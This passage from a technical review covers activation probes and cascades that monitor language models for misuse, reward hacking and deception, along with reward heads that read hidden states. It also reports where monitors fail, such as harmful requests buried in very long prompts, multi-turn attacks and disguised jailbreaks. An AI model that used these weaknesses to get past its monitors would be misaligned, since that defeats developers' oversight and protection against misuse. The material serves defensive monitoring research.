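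The AUROC fell by 0.14 to 0.26 when the training data came from elsewhere. This is several times larger than any gain in the previous table from changing the layer, although AUROC and F1 are not directly comparable. The best layer changed for only one of the three behaviours. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 is close to useless as a monitor. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the acceptable answers to patients, it caught 18% of the sycophantic ones.

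Wong and colleagues picked their layers on the test data, which gives the in-domain probes an unfair advantage. They also list only the best-scoring layers, so another layer might have generalized better to the new domain.

The results mildly favor the middle of the model. Neither layer 9 nor layer 35 was chosen in any of the six selections. If all five layers were equally good and the selections were independent, that would happen about 5% of the time.

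Experiments that keep the layer fixed are better evidence that training data matters. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on short trivia answers and tested them on long ones, the AUROC was about 0.10 lower than for probes trained on long answers. Adding more short examples didn't close the gap. Training on long answers and testing on short ones lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. All the probes read one layer from the middle of the model. One that learns how much weight to give each token missed 10% of the attacks in short prompts but 88% of those hidden in very long ones. After training on long prompts as well, it missed 1.3% of the attacks in long prompts. The extra data made training 22 times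 as expensive, and a better pooling rule did nearly as well without it.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on real ones. Adding just 32 examples from the datasets they tested on improved the results, and with more examples the probes outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model prompted to judge the conversations. A developer with limited time should therefore usually collect representative examples before refining the choice of layer.

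### Reading several layers at once

Some recent monitors read several layers instead of one. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. The probes read six layers spaced evenly from 30% to 90% depth. In the simpler designs, each layer has its own head, and the final score is the average over the heads whose training loss is below 0.6.

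On a balanced dataset, a head that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The cut-off therefore removes layers whose heads have learned little. The rule chooses layers using only the training loss, not the evaluation data.

The more complex probes combine six layers inside a single head. The strongest reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting when an AI agent was secretly working on a task its user hadn't requested. These results don't show how much of the performance came from using six layers, because the probes also had more parameters and a very large training set of about 153,000 conversations, and performance rose as the researchers added training data.

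*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also describes a reward-hacking monitor with a separate linear classifier at each layer it reads. The per-layer scores are evidence for a later decision and don't trigger any action themselves.

Reading several layers protects against a poor choice of any one layer, and averaging the heads' outputs helps when the heads make different mistakes. However, a developer must keep every layer up to the highest head, so if that head is at 90% depth, only the top tenth of the layers can be deleted.

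### How choosing the best layer inflates its score

Suppose a model has 36 layers and a probe on any of them has a true AUROC of 0.90. With a test set of about 130 harmful and 130 harmless examples, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 36 scores will be about 0.94 on average. A researcher who compares that score with the last layer's, which will average 0.90, will typically report a gain of about 0.04 even though all the layers are equally good.

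In practice, the inflation is smaller because all the probes are tested on the same examples and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If the layers share three quarters of the variance in their errors, the inflation halves to about 0.02. Comparing fewer layers also reduces it. With five layers and independent errors, the best score averages 0.92.

Wong and colleagues chose the layer for their in-domain biography probe using 93 test examples, of which 34 were reward hacks. The probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so choosing the best of five layers could have added up to about 0.04 to the reported 0.918. Their coding result is much more reliable because it uses 1,577 examples.

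Sawtell and colleagues also compared layers on the test set. With about 1,700 examples, a score near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.005, so picking the best of 24 layers would inflate the score by at most about 0.01. That could account for Qwen's gain of 0.01 on prompt injections. The gains of 0.02 for Llama Guard and 0.04 for DeBERTa are small but probably real.

### A sound way to choose a layer

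Keeping the examples used for choosing apart from the test set removes this inflation. Those examples should also differ from the training data in the ways that real traffic will. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Split the labelled data by source into training, validation and test sets. If the probe will face long prompts or new topics, put some in the validation set and keep different ones for the test.
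2. Train the same kind of head at every layer, or at every few layers in a large model, and include the last layer.
3. Repeat the training with different random seeds and different samples of the training data. For each layer, record the average and spread of the measure that matters in use, such as recall at a 1% false positive rate.
4. If several neighbouring layers do about equally well, choose one from the middle of the group. A single layer that stands well above its neighbours is more likely to be a fluke.
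5. Fix the layer, the seed and the threshold. Then run the chosen head and the last-layer head once on the test set, and report both results with their uncertainty.

Training with different seeds is useful for heads with hidden layers or learned pooling, because their weights can differ a lot between runs. The seed hardly matters for a penalised logistic regression on fixed activations, which has a single best solution. Resampling the training examples shows how stable that solution is.

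Kramár and colleagues followed much of this procedure when comparing types of head, though they kept the layer fixed. Their validation set contained ordinary requests unrelated to coding. They tested on coding requests, very long prompts, and attacks disguised to evade safety measures, none of which appeared in the validation set. They trained each type of head with 100 seeds and kept the seed that did best on validation.

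Choosing the best seed lowered error on the test set by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical seed, while switching from a linear probe with averaging to the best type of head lowered it by 0.039. The error measure gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The seed that did best on validation often did much worse on the test set than the seed that did best on that set, so even a careful validation set predicts performance on new data imperfectly.

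If the validation data comes from the same distribution as the training data, the procedure can pick a layer that works well only on that kind of text. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by five-fold cross-validation on their synthetic data. They didn't use the real conversations to choose the layer, so the choice didn't inflate the final scores. But they compared the layers only on synthetic text, even though they had development examples from four of the real datasets that could have served as a shifted validation set.

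The best depth can move in either direction, so there is no simple correction to apply. In the image experiments of Odonnat and colleagues, it moved earlier as the test photographs got worse. In the sycophancy experiment of Wong and colleagues, it moved later when the training data came from another domain.

A probe's threshold needs to be chosen as carefully as its layer. Wong and colleagues set the threshold of their deception probe to flag 5% of harmless cases in data like its training set. On the coding problems, the same threshold flagged nearly 10% of the honest answers and caught only half of the reward hacks.

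## Building a monitor from intermediate activations

Once a developer has chosen a layer, a linear head gives every token its own score there:

`s_t = w · h_t + b`

Here `h_t` is the activation of token t at that layer. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 scores, and a pooling rule has to combine them into one number before the monitor can apply its threshold.

### Pooling rules

The simplest rule is the mean:

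`score = sigmoid((s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) / T)`

Because the head is linear, averaging its token scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged activations. A developer can therefore train on one averaged vector per text and later apply the same w and b to single tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues did this in their exponential moving average (EMA) probe. They trained it with mean pooling. In use, the probe converts each token's score to `p_t = sigmoid(s_t)` and updates a running average that starts at zero:

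`E_t = 0.5 × p_t + 0.5 × E_(t−1)`

E is a running average in which the newest token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on, so only the last few tokens affect it much at any point. The text's score is the highest value E reaches. Single activations vary much more than averages do, and training this probe required a penalty on large weights 100 times as strong as the one for a probe that always reads one fixed token.

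Maximum pooling takes the highest single score, `max(s_t)`. Attention pooling learns how much each token should count:

`score = Σ exp(q · h_t) × (v · h_t) / Σ exp(q · h_t)`

The vector q sets a token's weight and the vector v sets its score, and training adjusts both. A final rule averages the scores within every window of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

Suppose a text has ten tokens. The seventh is harmful and scores 5, and the other nine are harmless and score −3 each. The mean is (5 − 27) / 10 = −2.2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor does not flag the text, although the seventh token alone would score 0.99. The EMA is about 0.05 after six tokens, rises to 0.52 at the seventh and falls to 0.28 at the eighth. The text's score is the highest of these values, 0.52, so the monitor flags it.

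If q · h is 3 for the harmful token and 0 for the others, attention pooling gives the harmful token 69% of the weight, and the text scores 0.93. The table shows what happens when the same token is among 999 harmless ones instead of nine.

| Pooling rule | Score with 10 tokens | Score with 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Highest EMA | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.93 | 0.06 |
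| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Attention pooling fails on the longer text because small weights add up. The harmful token has 20 times the weight of each of the 999 other tokens, but together they have about 50 times its weight.

Maximum pooling has the opposite weakness, because one accidental high score can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets such a score, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 63% for one of a million tokens. Averaging over a short window reduces this risk, because a single high score counts for less than several in a row.

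### Pooling rules on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems with their probes for cyberattack requests, which read the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had only 3,175 examples and no very long prompts. The long test prompts were mostly ordinary code, often nearly a million tokens of it. Some had a harmful request inserted at the start, at the end or before the last block of code.

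Each probe's threshold was set on validation data, and its test results were summarised as a weighted error. The weights are 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary request, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

| Classifier | Weighted test error (%) | Attacks missed, long prompts (%) | False alarms, long ordinary prompts (%) | Attacks missed, multi-turn conversations (%) |
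|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 6.18 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Linear probe, EMA | 8.63 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 |
| Attention probe | 3.53 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Maximum-pooling probe | 5.35 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 |
| Attention within windows (selected) | 2.64 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 2.04 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 |

The mean probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, but its weighted error was only 6.18% because the measure weights false alarms heavily. The EMA probe caught almost all of the same attacks but flagged more than one in eight ordinary long prompts, and its overall error was the highest in the table. The weighted error alone does not show that the two probes fail in opposite ways.

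Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that first passes each activation through a small two-layer network, which reduces it to 100 numbers. The probe then applies attention pooling within ten-token windows, using ten pairs of q and v, and keeps the highest result. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, such a head would have about 420,000 parameters, roughly 100 times as many as a linear head, but would add less than 0.01% to the trunk's computation.

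The comparison probably makes linear heads look worse than they are. On a set of public datasets with a different model, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression in an earlier study reached 0.94. The team attributes this gap to training settings it had tuned for larger heads. But better training would not fix the problem that averaging has with long prompts, since those settings suited the attention probe and it still missed most of the long attacks.

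The gap between the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash is small, with overlapping error bars, and the probe cost over 10,000 times less to run. McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that probes matched medium-sized language models on high-stakes conversations with about a millionth of the computation. But Flash did clearly better than the selected probe on attacks that build up over several turns of a conversation, missing half as many.

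### Scoring a response while the model writes it

The probes in the table read only the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a monitor that also reads the response as the model generates it. Some responses look harmful only when read with the prompt. For instance, a user can tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and the response will then look like a cooking recipe to a monitor that doesn't read the prompt.

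A monitor of this kind needs a pooling rule that it can update after every token. The maximum and the EMA need one stored number each. Attention pooling seems to require going back over all the earlier tokens, but Kramár and colleagues show that two stored numbers are enough, the total weight so far Z and the current score A. When a new token arrives with weight `e = exp(q · h)` and value `u = v · h`, the update is:

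`Z_new = Z + e`

`A_new = A + (e / Z_new) × (u − A)`

The computation per token is therefore the same at the end of a long response as at the start.

Training is harder because the labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph, and only one later gives instructions for building a weapon. If every token gets its exchange's label, the usual loss pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph, even though that paragraph is harmless.

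The Anthropic probe deals with this in two steps. It first averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't flag an exchange. With `z_t` as the averaged score, the training loss for an exchange is:

`loss = Σ a_t × BCE(y, sigmoid(z_t))`

`a_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j)`

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the log loss for a yes-or-no label. The label y is 1 for harmful exchanges and 0 for harmless ones. The weights `a_t` concentrate the loss on the positions where the probe's score is highest.

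For example, a harmful exchange might have just two positions, an innocent opening with z = −3 and a dangerous passage with z = 4. With equal weights, the opening would contribute 1.5 to the loss, and training would push its score up. With the new weights, the opening gets 0.1% of the total weight and contributes only 0.003, so its score can stay low. If the same scores occur in a harmless exchange, the false peak of 4 gets 99.9% of the weight and contributes about 4 to the loss, so training pushes that score down. This matches how the monitor operates, because a single high score is enough to stop a response.

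In use, the probe replaces the sliding window with an EMA, which needs one stored number instead of the last 16.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Claude's safeguards. They set each threshold so that the monitor refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. A probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones.

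### One layer or all of them

The Anthropic probe reads every layer of the trunk. It joins the activations for a token end to end and applies one linear head to the result:

`s_t = w · [h_(1,t); h_(2,t); …; h_(L,t)] + b`

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this head would have 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights. For a model with 46 layers and the same width, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the head would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

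With a probe on all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every smaller set of layers tried performed worse. This is the best published evidence for combining layers in a deployed type of monitor, but it is weak evidence about which depth is most useful. A probe on more layers also has more weights, so part of the gain could come from a more flexible head. All the probes were trained for the same task and on the same trunk, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations.

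No published test compares Google's single-layer probes with Anthropic's joined-layer design on the same model. Kramár and colleagues list the lack of an all-layer probe as a limitation of their work. Their pooling rules and Anthropic's joined layers address different problems, so a developer could combine them.

Using more layers increases the amount of activation data needed for training. At two bytes per number, the activations of one Llama 3 8B layer take up about 8 gigabytes per million tokens, and those of all 32 layers about 262 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the activations to disk once, which let them try many heads quickly. The Anthropic team found that moving so much data took longer than running the trunk again, so they recompute the activations during training and fit several heads on them at the same time.

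### Retraining a copy of the top layers

A head can also be much larger than those described so far. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues compared linear probes with classifiers made by retraining a copy of the main model's last layers. In this method, called branching, layers 1 to 31 of a 32-layer model run as usual, and their output goes to two versions of layer 32. The original continues with the answer to the user, while a copy that the developer has retrained classifies the prompt.

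Retraining the copy can't change the production model's answers, because the production model never uses the copy. Training the production model itself to classify prompts would risk side effects on its other abilities, and every update to the classifier would require changing the product.

The training set contained about 70,000 prompts, all written by Claude models. Half were attempts to get information about biological weapons and half were harmless. The researchers disguised many of them with translations, ciphers and known jailbreak templates (standard texts for getting past a model's refusals). The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions, some with disguises that were not in the training data, and 2,500 prompts that people had used successfully against models from the newer Claude 3.5 series. The harmless test prompts included questions chosen because they look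 dangerous.

For comparison, the team trained separate classifiers from smaller models of the same family. Running these classifiers took 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as running the main model.

| Detector | Illustrative cost (% of the main model) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1 | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| EMA probe | 0.1 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3 | About the same as the EMA probe |
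| One retrained layer | 4.25 | About the same as the 25% classifier |

The compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The suffix probe adds a short passage to the prompt, containing a question about whether the text includes harmful biological information. It then reads the activation of the passage's last token, where the trunk has gathered the relevant content. Running the extra tokens through the whole model accounts for the 3% and delays the start of the answer. The retrained layer uses the same passage, so the layer itself accounts for only 1.25%.

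One retrained layer did much better than a linear probe because it is a far bigger head. A copy of one Llama 3 8B layer has about 218 million parameters, and its attention step can compare tokens in ways it learned for this task.

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. This agrees with the team's finding that probe quality stayed high up to the final layer, since starting a branch lower only helps if the upper layers have lost information. All the branches ran to the top of the model, so the experiment can't show how well a single new layer would work if it were attached halfway up, with no layers after it.

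The retrained layers also generalized better than their validation results suggested. On held-out data similar to the training set, their loss was clearly higher than that of separate classifiers that did equally well on the test set. The retrained layers likely generalized better because they use the activations of a much larger model, which are more reliable when inputs are disguised in unfamiliar ways. A team that chose between the two designs by validation loss would have picked the more compute-intensive one for no benefit.

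### Cascades

A cheap monitor doesn't have to make the final decision. In a cascade, it screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a slower and more accurate classifier. The average cost per exchange is:

`total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost`

Here f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. Harmful requests are so rare that f depends almost entirely on harmless traffic.

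Anthropic's figures allow a worked example. Let the second-stage classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. Before the company used probes, its first stage was a separate model that cost about a third as much, and it passed on about 10% of traffic:

`0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43`

Over three quarters of that cost came from the first stage. The newer system uses the all-layer probe as its first stage, at a cost close to zero, and passes on 5.5%:

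`0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055`

The new total is about an eighth of the old one, which is also the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. Once the first stage uses almost no compute, total compute is proportional to f, so halving the probe's false alarms halves the total.

The paper reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with running a single classifier, built from an older model, on all traffic. Replacing the first stage with a probe accounts for a factor of about eight. The remaining factor of five comes from using a cascade and from better-optimised classifiers that need less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the first version of its classifiers.

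For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries, so more than 99 out of 100 exchanges that the probe passed on were judged harmless. The first published version had a rate of 0.38%, but two intermediate versions without probes refused only 0.036% and 0.038% of production traffic. The probe meant the system needed much less compute, and testers found serious weaknesses less often, but there is no sign that the probe reduced refusals.

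A cascade of this type can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. If the probe flags 98% of attacks and the second classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%. Developers set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computation but doesn't bother the user.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and only those in between go to a language model. To choose the thresholds, they begin by sending every prompt to the language model. They then switch prompts at the two ends of the score range to the probe, always starting with those where the switch adds the least error per language model call avoided. Switching can even reduce error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

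The best combination of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone. It used Flash for between 3% and 8% of prompts (the paper gives both figures). Another setting cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt and still had a slightly lower error than Flash. New data could change the order of these error rates because the uncertainty is large, but the cost saving is clear.

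### Why a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues also found that a cascade did slightly better than its strongest stage alone. They suggest that the two stages make different mistakes, so the first stage removes more of the second's false alarms than of its correct flags.

Anthropic's newer system makes direct use of this. When the probe passes an exchange on, the second stage doesn't discard the probe's score. The final score is a weighted sum of the two, before the sigmoid:

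`z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier`

On the test attacks, the probe combined with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly outperformed either one alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with a smaller text classifier helped much less, even though the smaller classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which is usually a reason for caution, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

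The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores had with each other. On its own this is weak evidence, because random noise in the probe's scores would also lower the correlation. The gain from combining the probe with the text classifier is more convincing, because noise would not improve the combination.

It is less clear why the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than the one behind the text classifier. It is also a linear head, whereas the text classifier is a whole network that Anthropic fine-tuned. Either fact could be the reason. Isolating the effect of reading activations would require comparing the probe with a text classifier made from Sonnet 4.

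### What an earlier layer adds

Most of the advantages so far come from reading activations and depend little on which layer they come from. A linear head takes the same compute at layer 16 as at layer 32, and the trunk has to run in full either way. None of these studies has tested whether a middle-layer probe differs more from a text classifier than a last-layer probe does.

A head on an earlier layer produces a score sooner. On a 32-layer model, a head on layer 16 can finish when the trunk is halfway through processing the prompt, and the system could skip the remaining layers for any prompt it blocks. With 5 refusals in every 10,000 queries, the compute saved is negligible. During generation, the score arrives earlier by only half the time it takes to produce one token. An all-layer probe lacks even this advantage because it has to wait for the last layer.

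The larger speed gain is over separate classifiers. A probe at any depth can score a token while the model is still computing the next one, but a separate classifier must first run the token through its own layers, which delays its score by at least one forward pass.

So the case for a middle layer in a monitor like these rests almost entirely on accuracy.

Probes also have drawbacks whichever layer they read. A probe's weights fit only the model it was trained on, so a developer must train a new probe for each new version of the model. Only someone with access to the model's activations can run a probe, which rules out most customers of closed models. In Anthropic's tests, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. A probe's output is a single number, so a human reviewer can't tell from it why the probe raised a flag.

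### Monitors in use in late 2026

Google and Anthropic have both put activation probes into their products. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini for misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic designed its cascade for production and described it in January 2026.

Classifiers have since taken on more work. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers on Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. When the cybersecurity classifiers detect such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Some of these classifiers may not read activations, so the list isn't evidence that probes now cover all these areas. The card also describes automated monitoring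 of activations during pre-release testing, for instance to find cases where the model internally represents its behaviour as wrong but doesn't mention this.

Other groups are building probes to monitor the model's own misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking in real time.

Anthropic has also adopted a method that reuses the main model's computation without a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called self-assessment. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to judge the safety of the conversation. The model keeps its attention results for earlier tokens in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. This resembles the suffix probe, except that the answer comes from the model's normal output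 rather than from a head on one of its layers.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes. The 1% rate is far above the 0.05% at which Anthropic's cascade flags traffic, and would be too high for blocking responses.

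Self-assessment runs after the response, so it can't stop a harmful answer as a probe can. But it covers many kinds of harm without a separate head for each, and it gives reviewers the type of harm, a priority score and a one-sentence explanation. Since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

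## Reward heads that read hidden states

A monitor is used to decide whether to act on a text, while a reward head is used to rank several responses. Most reward heads read the last layer, which works well with the usual training method because that method updates the trunk along with the head.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The standard reward model, a linear head on the last token's final activation, learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. As Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write it, the loss for each pair is:

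`loss = −log(sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected))`

The formula comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If both responses get the same reward, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response's reward is 2 higher than the other's and rises to 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on the weights.

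Ignoring the final normalisation, the loss falls fastest when the preferred response's last vector moves along the head's direction w and the rejected response's last vector moves the opposite way. Training adjusts the weights in every layer to produce these movements.

A linear head may not be the best choice, even when the trunk is trained to suit it. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for text and images, found that a one-layer head did worst and a two-layer head did best.

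### Whether fine-tuning removes the middle layers' advantage

Huo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of two finished reward models, which they kept fixed. The classifiers judged six qualities of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The study compared layers 4, 12, 24 and 32 of a 32-layer model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and layers 4, 8, 14 and 18 of an 18-layer Gemma model. Classifiers on the top layer consistently did best.

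The mismatch explanation predicts this result, which also agrees with the fine-tuned image models described earlier. But neither sweep included a layer between about 78% and 100% depth, so a layer just below the top might work equally well.

A middle layer can also become a good place for the head if the model is fine-tuned with the head attached there. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) cut Llama 3 models at half depth and attached a sparse autoencoder there. This network rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the set has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time. The researchers froze the autoencoder and trained the remaining layers and a linear head on about 80,000 preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

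They report better performance than conventional reward models. The models differed in more than depth, so the result doesn't show that middle layers work better than the final layer. It does suggest that half of the trunk's layers can be enough, as Pinto found with shortened models of molecules.

These results suggest that fine-tuning favours whichever layer the head reads during training. Moving a finished reward model's head to a middle layer will probably make the model worse, but a developer training a new one can choose the depth freely.

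### Where the score forms

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, projects every layer onto the direction that the finished head uses:

`score at layer l = w · h_l + b`

Nadaf measures how far through a reward model the gap between two responses' scores first reaches half its final size. He tested about 695 pairs of responses on two reward models based on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In Skywork-Reward, which has a single scalar head, the average depth was 90 to 93% for all four categories of pairs. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives, the average was 64 to 78%, and the depth varied far more between pairs.

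ArmoRM's earlier figure may not mean much, because the library averages the model's 19 directions, whereas the model itself weights them differently for each prompt. The final gaps were also only 0.02 to 0.10, so a small fluctuation in an early layer can easily cross the halfway mark.

Because the projection applies the last layer's direction to every other layer, the Skywork result shows only when the score appears in a form the last layer's head can use. The information may be available earlier, since Ding and Zhang's experiment showed that a middle layer can hold an answer that a head made for the last layer can't read.

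Nadaf's other measurements support the same conclusion. Each step adds its output to the residual stream, so the reward is the sum of one contribution per step (again ignoring the final normalisation). In Skywork-Reward, the feedforward steps of the last three layers made the largest contributions. Nadaf then replaced each step's output with its output on the other response in the pair and measured how much the reward changed. On one helpfulness pair, replacing the output of the first layer's feedforward step changed the reward most, by about 30 units, while replacing the outputs of late steps barely changed it.

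Across the 64 steps, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only one pair in each of three categories. Plausibly, the last layers write the score in the direction the head reads, using content that earlier layers computed.

### Correctness is readable at every depth

A reward head can also read the hidden states of the model that wrote the response, without changing that model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, began with a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the model solve competition mathematics problems, averaged each solution's activations at each layer, and reduced each average to 50 numbers. From these numbers, a linear classifier predicted whether the solution was correct with about 80% accuracy at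 every layer.

The model solved 47% of such problems in a single attempt, so always guessing "wrong" would score only about 53%. But a classifier can also do well by recognising hard problems, and it can read a problem's topic and wording from early layers. That would help explain the flat curve, but recognising difficulty doesn't help to choose between two solutions to the same problem.

Choosing between solutions is the task in best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N responses and a reward head picks one. Guo and colleagues built a head for this called SWIFT. It joins a token's activations from all layers into one vector `h_t` and computes two numbers from it, a reward and a gate:

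`r_t = w · h_t + b`

`g_t = sigmoid(v · h_t + c)`

`R = Σ g_t × r_t / Σ g_t`

The gate sets each token's weight, much as in attention pooling. For a model with 32 layers plus the embedding and a width of 4,096, the head has about 270,000 parameters. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 problems per dataset, with eight solutions per problem, using cross-entropy on whether each solution was correct.

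SWIFT was compared with six ordinary reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen response, averaged over three generators and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

| Task | Best ordinary reward model (%) | Eurus-7B, fine-tuned on the task (%) | SWIFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
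| Algebra word problems (AQuA-RAT) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

The fine-tuned Eurus-7B is the fairer comparison, because the other reward models were not trained on these generators' solutions. SWIFT still outscores it on all five tasks, by 0.6 to 8 points.

SWIFT can use just a few layers with little loss of accuracy. With layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy on the three mathematics datasets was 74.5%, compared with 74.6% with all layers.

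A version that read only the model's logits, the scores for each possible next token, averaged 52.8% on MATH, against 57.5% for the full version. The logits are a linear function of the normalised last-layer vector, so in principle a linear head can read as much from them as from that vector. The gap might therefore mean that earlier layers add useful information, or that logits are harder to train on.

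*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) directly compares reward heads that read from different layers. The head is a small transformer, with about 2 million parameters, that reads the generator's activations at the end of each reasoning step. Its training loss has the Bradley–Terry form, applied to correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. On school mathematics, with Qwen3 generators of four sizes, the upper layers generally worked best. The last layer was competitive, though nearby layers sometimes matched or beat it.

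For the 1.7-billion-parameter generator, Li and Zhu also measured AUROC within each problem, which removes any benefit from recognising hard problems. A head on the last layer reached 0.714 and one on the last four layers reached 0.724, but this gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. A similarly small head that read the solution's text reached only 0.519. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on mathematical reasoning did better than the hidden-state head on the hardest problems.

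The results so far support reading the generator's activations more strongly than they support any particular layer.

### Preference is harder to read than correctness

Whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on who judges it, and a model's activations often reflect how confident it is. Human preference, however, depends on several qualities, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained only to predict text to weigh them as the raters do.

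In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a model's activations were for pairs of responses. Two responses with the same label (both preferred or both rejected) were more similar than two with different labels, and the gap grew in deeper layers. In deep layers, responses with similar activations also tended to get similar scores from a reward model. The researchers therefore use the last layer's activations as an extra input to their reward head.

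This suggests reading preference from a later layer than correctness, but it doesn't establish which layer, because a trained head can use distinctions too small to show up in overall similarity.

Studies that trained linear probes disagree about whether the last layer is worse than earlier ones. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a probe some layers before the end beat one on the last layer at every model size, on three benchmarks of responses about images. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the model's own preferences. They had a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2, improved smoothly through the first half of the network and then stayed level.

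How well a fixed trunk encodes human preference may matter more. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested linear probes on 8,000 pairs of chatbot replies, using a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the text through the same layers four times. The best probe picked the preferred reply about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading all four passes instead of only the last did not help. Fine-tuned reward models often exceed 90% on other preference datasets. Part of that gap probably comes from training the trunk, though the datasets differ and even people choose almost at random on some pairs.

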